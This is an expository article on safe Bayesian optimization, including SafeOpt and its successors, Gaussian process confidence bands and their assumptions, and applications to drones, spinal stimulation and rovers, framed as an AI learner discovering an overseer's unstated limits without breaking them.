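# Learning what overseers forbid without trying it: safe Bayesian optimization and the limits of its guarantees

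## The problem and the tools: what such a learner may do and what it has to assume

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for searching among actions with uncertain effects, on the condition that every action tried meets a required standard. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) formulated the problem as most later work still does. In one of its examples, a therapist looks for a pattern of electrical stimulation that helps a patient with a spinal cord injury, and may not apply a painful pattern during the search. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists quadrotors, legged robots and rotational drives among the machines that engineers have since tuned this way.

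The same mathematics applies to a problem with AI systems that act on people's behalf. People forbid such a system from taking some actions but rarely manage to write down the whole rule, and when a mistake would be irreversible, the system cannot learn the rule by breaking it. The *overseer* is the person or group whose rule determines which actions are permitted, and the *learner* is the system that has to find out what the rule is.

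### The task

Let D be the set of actions available to the learner. A *margin function* f, unknown to the learner, gives each action x in D a score f(x). The overseer permits x if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a fixed threshold, and forbids it otherwise. In round t the learner takes an action xₜ and observes a noisy score yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ. To be safe, the learner must choose actions with f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round, including the first.

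The learner starts from a *seed set* S₀, a few actions known to be permitted. As scores come in, it maintains a *certified set* of actions that it has concluded are permitted and allows itself to take. In Sui and colleagues' version, the learner also tries to maximize the score, while other versions have a separate objective. The safety problem is much the same either way.

The learner sees a score, not only a verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden". If scores fall as the learner approaches the edge of what the overseer permits, they give it some warning, which a run of identical "permitted" verdicts would not.

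Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained Bayesian optimization, which allows violations during the search as long as the final solution satisfies the constraint, from safe Bayesian optimization, which requires every sample to satisfy it. Their example of the safe case is a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value. Some methods fall in between and allow a fixed number of failures. Guarantees for sequential decisions also vary in strictness. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the share of episodes with a violation larger than any fixed size shrinks to zero as the episodes accumulate, and notes that earlier algorithms of its type could be unsafe in half of all episodes while their average policy was safe. That is real progress for a constraint on energy use, for example, but it does little for the cases in Liaw and Plaut's *Learning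 When Not to Learn* (2025), where a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving better afterwards.

### Acting and asking

A learner can find out what its overseers forbid in two ways. In a *query by acting*, it carries out an action and observes the feedback, as when a babysitter lets a child stay up ten minutes past the usual hour and hears what the parents think when they come home. The action therefore has to be permitted already. In a *query by asking*, the learner describes or shows an action to a person without carrying it out, as when the babysitter phones the parents to ask whether the child may watch a certain film. The learner can ask about forbidden actions in this way.

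A learner that queries by acting can only work outward from actions it has already certified. Sui and colleagues point out that it may therefore never reach some permitted actions, however many observations it makes, because a stretch of actions it cannot certify separates them from the seed set. A learner that queries by asking a person can ask about actions beyond that stretch. But the person's answer depends on how well the description matched the action and how carefully the person judged it, whereas a score obtained by acting comes from the action itself.

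Guarantees for one kind of query do not carry over to the other. A proof about acting typically assumes that each observation is the true score plus well-behaved noise, which does not cover a misleading description. A theorem that limits the number of questions to a mentor does not help a learner that has no one to ask. Liaw and Plaut study such a learner, which in each round either commits to a risky action or abstains. Abstaining carries no penalty, but the learner does not find out what would have happened if it had committed.

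### Predicting the score of an untried action

Most methods of safe Bayesian optimization predict untried scores by *Gaussian process regression*. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions: for any finite list of actions it treats the scores as jointly normally distributed. Two choices fix the model. One is a prior mean, usually zero. The other is a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the scores of x and x′. In the standard formulas, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also use, the prediction μ(x) and the variance σ²(x) after t observations are

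μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of observed scores, K is the t × t table of kernel values between the tried actions, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and the tried actions, λ is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance is the prior variance at x minus the part the observations account for.

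For example, let actions be numbers on a line, let the threshold be 0, and take the squared-exponential kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The learner has tried actions 0 and 1 and observed scores of 1.0 and 0.8, with noise variance 0.01. The kernel value between the two actions is 0.607, and (K + λI)⁻¹y has entries 0.805 and 0.309. For the untried action 1.5, the kernel values are 0.325 and 0.882, so the prediction is 0.325 × 0.805 + 0.882 × 0.309 = 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

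| Untried action | Prediction μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.94 | −1.92 |

The learner puts a *confidence band* μ(x) ± βσ(x) around the prediction, where β is the *width multiplier*, and certifies an action when the lower edge of the band is at or above the threshold. Action 1.2 passes with β = 1 or β = 2. Action 1.5 passes with β = 1 but fails with β = 2, and the two formulas do not determine which multiplier is right. At action 3.0, the two observations barely change the prediction from the prior.

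The variance formula does not include the observed scores. If the second score had been 0.1 instead of 0.8, a much steeper fall, every standard deviation in the table would be unchanged. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* and recommend using the data to choose the kernel. That advice is harder to follow when all of the learner's data come from permitted actions.

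### Kernel, norm and Lipschitz constant

A kernel measures how similar two actions are, and so how much the learner can infer about one from observing the other. The squared-exponential kernel equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth sets how quickly it falls. Raising the bandwidth in the example from 1 to 2, with the same two observations, lowers the standard deviation at action 1.5 from 0.40 to 0.19 and raises the lower edge μ − 2σ from −0.28 to 0.28. The learner then certifies the action without having learned anything new about the overseer.

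Each kernel comes with a set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The set contains every weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The *RKHS norm* ‖f‖ is a single number for how complex a function is by the standard of that kernel. For a finite sum,

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 under the example's kernel has norm 1. In general, the norm is large when a function takes large values or is rough, as Kanagawa and colleagues explain. A function that jumps has no finite norm under the usual kernels. The model therefore excludes an overseer who scores every permitted action 1 and every forbidden action 0, with a sharp line between them on a continuous scale of actions.

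The *Lipschitz constant* is a simpler notion, an upper limit on how fast the score can change per unit of distance. A function has Lipschitz constant L when

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is the distance between actions. Suppose the learner knows without error that f(1) = 0.8. If L = 1, it can certify every action within 0.8 of action 1. If L = 2, it can go only half as far.

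A bound on a function's norm also bounds its slope. For the kernel in the example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that a function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B. A Lipschitz bound does not imply a norm bound, because a tent-shaped function has a finite Lipschitz constant but also a kink, and every function in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel is smooth. The norm bound is therefore the stronger assumption. It is also harder to justify in practice. Fiedler and colleagues call it very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge, whereas an engineer may at least have some idea of how sharply a machine responds to a dial.

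### One action, or all actions at all times

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probability of being right and the actual frequency of being right. For a safe learner the question is what exactly has to be right. The standard deviation σ(x) describes uncertainty at one action at one moment. The requirement in Fiedler and colleagues is much stricter:

P[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

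With probability at least 1 − δ, the band has to contain the true function for all actions and all rounds at once. If the lower edge is wrongly above the threshold at even one forbidden action, that action enters the certified set and the learner may carry it out.

Under a normal distribution, a multiplier of 1.96 gives 95% coverage at one action. The crudest way to cover 100 actions jointly with 95% probability is to divide the permitted 5% equally among them, which takes a multiplier of about 3.5. Dividing it across 20 rounds as well takes about 4.2. Scores of neighbouring actions are correlated, so the multiplier needed is smaller, but there is no general reason to expect it to be near 1.96.

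A 95% Bayesian interval is right 95% of the time on average over functions drawn from the prior, but the overseer's rule is one fixed function, and only the noise varies. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that the usual interval will not be well calibrated unless the true function is a draw from the prior with the specified kernel. Assuming that the function has a finite RKHS norm does not solve this, because a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one whenever that space is infinite-dimensional. The safety proofs therefore fix the true function, assume a known bound B on its norm, and derive a β that grows with B, the noise level and the confidence demanded.

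The learner must also assume something about the noise, usually that it is *sub-Gaussian*. This means that the error ε has mean zero and that its large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a stated width R. Formally, the expected value of exp(sε) is at most exp(R²s²/2) for every number s. These assumptions are still in use. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound, and a starting policy that is safe under every model the prior allows.

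### Two overseers with the same answers

Even a learner that only has to be careful needs some of this apparatus, for a reason unrelated to Gaussian processes.

Data from permitted actions alone cannot certify that a new action is permitted. Suppose an action is forbidden if its score falls below 0. A lenient overseer scores every action 1, while a strict one scores every action the learner has tried so far 1 and the action it is considering next −1. The learner's records are the same under both overseers, so it must behave the same way under both. If it takes the new action, it breaks the strict overseer's rule, and if it refuses, it gives up something the lenient overseer permits. More data of the same kind would not help, because even after a thousand permitted actions, an overseer consistent with all of them could still forbid the next.

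Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, turn this reasoning into a definition. They begin with a class of functions that might be the rule, discard those inconsistent with the observations, and certify an action only if every remaining function permits it. They also note that learning is impossible without an initial set of safe actions. If the class contains all functions, the certified set never grows beyond this initial set and the actions already tried. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and Vignola and colleagues call it "generally ill-posed".

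An assumption helps by excluding the strict overseer, and we can calculate how much it excludes. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that, for exact observations, σ(x) equals the largest prediction error at x over all functions with norm at most 1. So if two overseers agree on all the data and their margin functions have norm at most B, those functions differ at x by at most 2Bσ(x). In the running example, now with exact scores and B = 2, the scores still possible at action 1.2 run from 0.45 to 0.94, so every such overseer permits it. At action 1.5 they run from −0.13 to 1.20, so two overseers who satisfy the assumption and gave identical answers at actions 0 and 1 can disagree about whether to permit it, and the learner has to avoid it.

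Other assumptions change what a learner can guarantee is safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) assumes convexity, meaning that if two policies are safe, so is any policy whose average features are a mixture of theirs. The largest set the learner can then certify as safe is the convex hull of the demonstrations, so it can interpolate between demonstrations but not go beyond them.

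Even a sensible assumption is not enough when the learner faces situations far from the known cases. Liaw and Plaut prove this with two reward functions that have the same Lipschitz constant L and agree at the origin, the one situation known to be good. Committing always earns 1 under the mild function, but under the harsh one it earns 1 minus L times the distance from the origin. Suppose every situation the learner meets over T rounds lies at distance T. A learner that never commits loses T in total if the mild function is true, and one that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 if the harsh function is true, so no strategy keeps the loss small in both cases.

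A guarantee built on such assumptions can fail in three ways. First, the band may be too narrow. In the example, the learner certifies action 1.5 with β = 1 but not with β = 2. Second, the kernel may not fit the rule, which is called *kernel misspecification*. The true margin function is then rougher than the kernel and the norm bound allow, and even a correctly computed band can miss it. Third, the feedback may be poor. The proofs treat each score as the truth plus sub-Gaussian noise, but a person who supplies the scores may misjudge an action in the same direction every time. The formulas above also require numerical ratings, and Stenger and colleagues expect people to find it much harder to rate a performance on a numerical scale than to say which of two performances was better.

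## SafeOpt: extending the permitted actions from a known start

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) enlarges a seed set step by step. The learner takes an action it has certified, uses the score to certify further actions, and chooses its next action from the enlarged set. Most later algorithms keep this loop and change one part of it.

### One round of the algorithm

In each round, the learner first computes the confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every action and intersects it with the intervals from all earlier rounds. The lower edge ℓₜ(x) therefore never falls, and the upper edge uₜ(x) never rises. For actions in the seed set, the interval starts as [h, ∞), because the learner already knows that their scores meet the threshold h.

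The learner then updates the certified set. It certifies an action x′ if some action x that it has already certified satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where L is the assumed Lipschitz constant. In other words, each certified action x certifies everything within a distance of (ℓₜ(x) − h)/L. Since the lower edges never fall, the certified set never shrinks.

The learner considers two kinds of certified action. A *potential maximizer* is one whose upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the set, so it may still be the best. A *potential expander* is one that may enlarge the set, because at least one new action would pass the test above if the expander's score equaled its own upper edge. The learner carries out the potential maximizer or expander with the widest interval, uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x), observes the score, and recomputes the Gaussian process for the next round.

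SafeOpt can choose the candidate with the widest interval and still be cautious, because every candidate has already passed the safety test. Trying an action whose score is nearly known would reveal little. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always takes the certified action with the highest upper edge. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes skipped actions that scored only just above the threshold, which are often the ones that extend the set, and then got stuck at a local optimum.

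### A spending limit

Suppose an assistant buys supplies for an office, at prices from 0 to 200 dollars. The overseer accepts anything up to 120 dollars but has not said so, and gives a score after each purchase. The true margin function is f(x) = (120 − x)/10, where x is the price, and the threshold is 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the observed scores are exact. The assistant cannot know this, so it allows for an error of 1 in either direction. It starts from a 20-dollar purchase that it knows is permitted, and assumes a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 per dollar, twice the true slope.

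The score at 20 dollars is 10, so the lower edge is 9. At a slope of 0.2, the score could not fall from 9 to 0 in less than 45 dollars, so the assistant certifies every purchase up to 65 dollars. It then buys something at the new limit and repeats the calculation.

| Purchase tried | Score | Lower edge | New certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 65 |
| 65 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 87.5 |
| 87.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 98.75 |
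| 98.75 | 2.125 | 1.125 | 104.375 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 110 dollars. At 110 the true score is 1 and the lower edge of the band is 0, so the assistant can go no further. It never certifies purchases between 110 and 120 dollars, although the overseer would accept them. This loss comes from the width of the band, and if repeated purchases narrowed the band to plus or minus 0.1, the limit would approach 119 dollars.

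Overestimating the Lipschitz constant mainly slows the assistant down. With L = 1, each step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, so the assistant needs 43 steps instead of 7 to come within a dollar of 110.

Underestimating L is much worse. With L = 0.05, the lower edge of 9 at 20 dollars lets SafeOpt certify every purchase from there up to 200 dollars, including an 80-dollar range of forbidden purchases. If we give untried purchases the interval that the assumed constant allows, the score at 200 dollars could be anything from 0 to 20. That is the widest interval in the set, so SafeOpt would choose the 200-dollar purchase next instead of approaching the forbidden purchases gradually.

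The overseer's score of −8 would then disprove the assumption, since a fall from 10 to −8 over 180 dollars takes a slope of 0.1. But SafeOpt doesn't check for this. The lower edge at 20 dollars is still 9, which still certifies purchases up to 200 dollars, so the forbidden purchase stays in the certified set. Even the first step from 20 dollars crosses the true limit if L is below 0.09, only 10% under the correct value.

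### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that the true margin function has Lipschitz constant L and that its norm under the chosen kernel has a known bound. The noise must average zero whatever has happened before, and must never exceed a known size. The seed set must be nonempty, and the overseer must permit every action in it. The width multiplier must follow the theorem's formula.

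To say what the learner can then achieve, the theorem needs a definition of what it can reach. Suppose the learner can determine scores only to within an error of ε. Starting from a set S of permitted actions, it can add every action x for which some x′ in S satisfies

f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h

Repeating this step from the seed set until it adds no more actions gives the *reachable set*. No learner that relies on this Lipschitz constant and estimates the scores only to within ε can certify any action outside this set. In the spending example, ε is 1 and the reachable set ends at 110 dollars.

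Under these assumptions, the following two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every action the learner carries out, in every round, has a score of at least h.
- From some round t* onwards, the action the learner recommends scores within ε of the best action in the reachable set.

The probability applies to the whole run, so with δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty may contain a violation. This is far stricter than allowing one action in twenty to be forbidden. But the theorem doesn't limit the number or size of the violations in such a run, which could contain a single purchase at 121 dollars or a long series at 200.

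The second statement comes with a bound on how long the learner may take. For a band of μ ± βσ, t* is the smallest number of rounds with

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

where β and γ take their values at round t*, N is the number of actions reachable with perfect knowledge of the scores, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²) for noise variance σ². The quantity γ is the most information that t* observations can carry about the function. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large.

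For purchases in whole dollars, N is 120. With a noise variance of 1 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is about 1,400, and the guaranteed number of rounds is that figure times β²γ. Few overseers would score that many purchases. But this is a worst-case bound, and the experiments below needed between 30 and a few hundred trials. The safety guarantee does not depend on t* and holds from the first round.

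Sui and colleagues write that, in practice, one can drop the Lipschitz constant L and certify each action by the lower edge of its own band. Most of the applications did this because engineers rarely know L. Certification then depends on the kernel, as it depended on L in the spending example, and a kernel that assumes too much smoothness fails in much the same way as a value of L that is too small.

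### Permitted actions on the far side of a forbidden one

Suppose the overseer also accepts purchases of 150 dollars or more, because the finance office checks those separately, and forbids only purchases between 120 and 150. The assistant will never find this out by buying things, even if its Lipschitz constant is correct and its confidence band contains the true values.

A certified action can certify only actions that are closer to it than the nearest forbidden one. To see why, let x be any certified action and z any forbidden one, so that f(z) < h. By the Lipschitz condition, f(x) is at most f(z) + L · d(x, z), which is less than h + L · d(x, z). The lower edge at x, ℓₜ(x), is no higher than f(x), so the distance over which x can certify other actions, (ℓₜ(x) − h)/L, is smaller than d(x, z). On a line of prices, the learner therefore cannot get past a forbidden price. When actions vary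 in two or more respects, it may be able to go round a forbidden region if a wide enough corridor of permitted actions leads to the other side.

The learner also cannot tell which group an uncertified action belongs to. It has not certified purchases at 115, 130 or 160 dollars, and it cannot tell that the overseer would forbid only the one at 130. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, therefore aim only for the best action that the learner can reach safely from its seed set. The simplest remedy is to add a permitted action from the far side to the seed set, but somebody has to supply that action.

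A kernel can sometimes connect permitted actions separated by forbidden ones instead. Suppose an assistant may send messages at 10 a.m. but not at 3 a.m. With a kernel that repeats every 24 hours, good scores at 10 a.m. today also certify sending at 10 a.m. tomorrow, even though sending is forbidden during the night between. If the overseer's rule does not repeat daily, the same kernel can certify forbidden actions.

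Gaps in the list of available actions can also stop the learner. If the assistant may buy only in multiples of 10 dollars, it stops at 100, because from there it can certify only another 5 dollars. The problem grows quickly with the number of settings an action has, because any list short enough to compute with leaves large gaps between neighbouring actions. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* that SafeOpt could not expand from its initial points in a test with 1,000 settings.

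Wei and colleagues' own algorithm, HdSafeBO, searches near the best permitted action found so far and admits an action when the upper edge of its band, rather than the lower one, is above the threshold. This lets it search several separate permitted regions, but it gives up most of the safety guarantee. The proof shows only that each action is permitted with some chosen probability α, and the upper edge is a valid criterion only when α is below 0.5. Wei and colleagues argue that in many applications a fair share of actions is safe even under random search. The weaker guarantee may be good enough when a failed trial does little harm, but no overseer would accept worse than even odds that an irreversible action is permitted.

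### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a robot, a small commercial drone with four rotors called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The action is a pair of numbers, the *gains*, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target position and to its own speed. With bad gains, the drone becomes unstable and may crash.

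In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways within five seconds, while overhead cameras tracked it. The score penalized the remaining error and the control effort. The learner could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including positive values that the researchers knew would cause a crash. It started from one pair that kept the drone stable but steered it poorly. Lowering those gains further would have made the drone unstable.

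Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant. To find potential expanders without it, their version adds an imaginary observation equal to the upper edge of the confidence interval, recomputes the Gaussian process, and checks whether any new pair of gains would pass. They chose a cautious kernel, under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could lead to very different performance. They had to set the threshold below the starting controller's score, because without that margin the method could not certify any neighbouring controller as safe.

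The learner began close to the initial gains, then spread its trials more widely across the certified set, and finally refined the best candidates. Performance never fell below the threshold in 30 trials, and the controller it found responded quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun where the uncertainty was greatest, with both gains at 0.1, which makes the controller unstable.

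The comparison shows what the safety test adds, but 30 trials without a failure are weak evidence about the rate of violations. Even if the trials had been independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The researchers also set the multiplier to 2 rather than to the value the theorem requires. And they applied the threshold to performance because they expected an unstable controller to score much worse than a stable one, which is reasonable but unproved.

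A single score cannot measure both performance and safety when the two conflict, as they may when a drone's shortest route runs right past an obstacle. The 2021 version by Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gives the learner one function to maximize and any number of separate margin functions, each with its own measurement. One of these could be the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. An action enters the certified set only if it passes the test for every margin. This is closer to the position of an AI system that must obey several rules as well as do its job well.

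### Scores that come from people and patients

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings, using a public dataset in which 943 people had rated 1,682 films. The learner recommends a film, receives the rating the person had given it, and must avoid films rated below a threshold, the average of all ratings. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi* and went on to *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. An ordinary algorithm without the safety test recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had disliked, within its first four recommendations. Across all users, SafeOpt did recommend films below the threshold, but very rarely.

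In the same paper, Sui and colleagues used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each action was a choice of electrodes, and the score was the muscle activity that the stimulation produced. SafeOpt again explored a large part of the reachable set, while the ordinary algorithm soon chose configurations that scored below the threshold. But the kernel had been fitted to 351 recorded stimulations at 126 configurations, and a learner starting on a new animal with one known safe configuration does not have such data.

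The trial with a human patient used StageOpt, a modified version of SafeOpt from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018). StageOpt first tries only potential expanders, until the certified set stops growing or a time limit runs out, and then looks for the best action inside that set. SafeOpt mixes the two tasks, which can delay expansion. In the spending example, after the purchases at 65 and 87.5 dollars, the widest interval belongs to a free item, whose score could be anywhere from 5 to 15. SafeOpt would try that item, in case it had the highest score, before moving the limit further.

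Mixing the tasks causes more trouble when safety and usefulness have different units, because a rule that picks the widest interval must then compare, for example, degrees of temperature with newtons of gripping force. Separate stages avoid this comparison and also allow different questions at different times. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that clinicians could ask a patient only about comfort in the first stage and measure the benefit later. In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner.

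The team aimed to improve the grip of the patient, who was paralysed in all four limbs. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks with a 32-electrode array. The algorithm chose the electrode pattern, while the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm used preferences between patterns, rather than numerical ratings, to assess their benefit. The physicians were confident that the certified set had reached its full extent after 300 to 400 trials. The algorithm never tried an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

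No violation in 564 trials is much stronger evidence than none in 30. If the trials had been independent, it would put the violation rate below about 0.5%. But all the trials were on one patient, and the model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation doesn't change. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues point this out. Practice or recovery over the ten weeks of rehabilitation may account for part of the improvement. The assumption also matters for safety, because a pattern that was comfortable in the first week stays certified as safe even if the patient has since become more sensitive to it.

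Measuring comfort also differs from measuring a position in space. The patient can report comfort only after the stimulation, so each measurement is a query by acting. A patient who tolerates discomfort in the hope of getting better will consistently give scores that are too high. Wei and colleagues later ran their own stimulation experiment with safety scores from the patient and therapists, but they used HdSafeBO, which has a much weaker guarantee.

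Other researchers have since applied the idea to the brain as well as the spinal cord. *SAFE-OPT* (2024), which uses a separate algorithm from SafeOpt despite its name, searched for deep brain stimulation settings in rats. It found a high amplitude within the animal's own safety limit and needed about as many samples as ordinary Bayesian optimization.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, give reasons for caution. Slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure, and the safe limit differs between patients. Measurements are also very noisy; in one experiment they cite, stimulation shortened reaction times by only 0.185 standard deviations. In their simulations, standard methods did not reliably find the best settings when the largest possible effect was below 0.3 standard deviations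 of the noise, even after many hundreds of trials. They had given the optimizer the true safety boundary, so a learner that also has to discover the boundary from measurements this noisy faces a harder task. To estimate an action's score to within 0.3 standard deviations with 95% confidence, it would have to repeat that action more than 40 times.

### Being able to return, and exploring only where the task leads

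So far the learner could choose any certified action in any round, but often one action determines which others are available next. An assistant may be permitted to pay a non-refundable deposit and then find that both paying the balance and cancelling the order are forbidden. Every action it took was permitted, but it now has no permitted way to continue.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) handles this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It treats the task as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action moves the learner from one state to another. A new state must pass the usual test on its score, and the learner must be able to reach it from states already certified and return to them through certified states. The theorem still guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner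 visits no forbidden state and explores, in a limited number of measurements, everything it can safely reach and return from. The proof requires that the learner know in advance exactly where each action leads. A rover crossing mapped terrain nearly meets this condition, but an assistant dealing with other people usually does not.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated such a rover on terrain data from Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck. A version that kept both safety tests but did not look for potential expanders was safe but covered only a small part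 of the area.

All these algorithms are designed to map the whole reachable set, or at least its boundary, even when the task doesn't need it. This takes time, and near the boundary even a small error in the band is enough for them to certify a forbidden action as safe. GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) explores only as far as the task requires. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) designed it to be added to any existing algorithm that proposes actions without regard to safety.

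GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of actions that are permitted even if the scores are as low as the band allows, and an optimistic set of actions that might still be permitted. The task algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set. If the action is also in the pessimistic set, the learner carries it out. Otherwise GoOSE tries certified actions that give information about the proposal, until it can either certify the proposal or establish that it never could at the required accuracy. If it can't certify the proposal, it removes that action and asks for another.

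In the spending example, an assistant that needs a 60-dollar item can buy it immediately, because the 20-dollar purchase already certifies purchases up to 65 dollars. For a 90-dollar item, it must first make purchases at 65 and 87.5 dollars. For a 115-dollar item, GoOSE eventually rejects the target and requests an alternative. An assistant that only needs items costing 60 dollars or less never tests the overseer's limit.

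The theorem guarantees the same safety as before, and in the worst case GoOSE needs no more measurements than full exploration would. On 800 artificial maps, it found a safe path to a given destination with about 40% of the samples SafeMDP needed, and on terrain from 16 sites on Mars it needed 30%. For the Mars runs, Turchetta and colleagues first adjusted the kernel to each site using 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations. They note that such measurements could come from satellite images in practice, but a learner that can only query by acting would not have them.

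## Ten thousand runs of SafeOpt: what a confidence band of the wrong width does

The drone's 30 trials were too few to show whether a width multiplier of 2 makes the confidence band wide enough. Fiedler and colleagues therefore tested SafeOpt in simulation, with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. Because they generated the functions themselves, they could count every violation.

### The multiplier that the theorem requires

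Most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now take their multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here B is the assumed upper bound on the norm of the margin function, R is the width of the sub-Gaussian noise, and δ is the probability of failure the overseer will tolerate over the whole run. The term γₜ₋₁ is the *maximum information gain*, which also appeared in SafeOpt's bound on exploration time.

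The formula has two parts because the prediction has two sources of error. Even with exact scores, the prediction at an untried action x could be wrong by up to Bσ(x). Noise in the scores adds an error that Chowdhury and Gopalan prove is at most σ(x) times the square-root term. That term grows as scores accumulate, because the band has to hold in every round, whatever actions the learner chose. With a squared-exponential kernel it grows slowly, since γ increases only like a power of the logarithm of t.

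The original SafeOpt theorem used an older, far larger multiplier, √(2B² + 300γₜ₋₁ ln³(t/δ)). For B = 10, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the older formula gives about 810 in round 20, compared with about 15 for the newer one.

Even the newer formula is awkward to use, because γ is a maximum over every set of actions the learner might have tried. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity that the learner can calculate from its own data. For their SafeOpt experiments, Fiedler and colleagues use a slightly tighter version, which follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove an essentially equivalent inequality. The resulting multiplier is

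βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where K and λ are the same as in the regression formulas and det is the determinant. Half of ln det(I + K/λ) is the information that the scores at the tried actions carry. The formula therefore has nearly the same structure as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, with the information actually gathered in place of the maximum.

In the earlier example, the learner had tried actions 0 and 1. With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln det(I + K/λ) is 8.8 and 2 ln(1/δ) is 6.0, so the multiplier is β = 2 + √14.8 = 5.8. The learner can then certify actions up to about 1.1. If β were 2, it would certify actions up to about 1.37, almost four times as far beyond action 1.

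The probability of failure δ has little effect on the multiplier β. Cutting δ 500-fold, from 0.05 to 0.0001, raises β only from 5.8 to 7.2. The norm bound B has a much larger effect, because each unit added to B adds one unit to β.

### Two, three or four

Published implementations replace the formula with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list a multiplier of 2 for the drone and for SafeMDP's simulated Mars rover, 3 for a robot-learning method called GoSafe, and 4 for its successor, GoSafeOpt. They know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants with a theoretically valid multiplier, and they infer that Sui and colleagues' original experiments also relied on a heuristic. Engineers used heuristics because the proven bands were often so wide that the algorithm could not explore at all.

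Setting the multiplier β to a constant such as 2 voids the theorem's guarantee, because the required multiplier is always larger than B, the bound on the margin function's norm. If that norm is 10, the multiplier must exceed 10 even before accounting for noise. A band with β = 2 may still contain the function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

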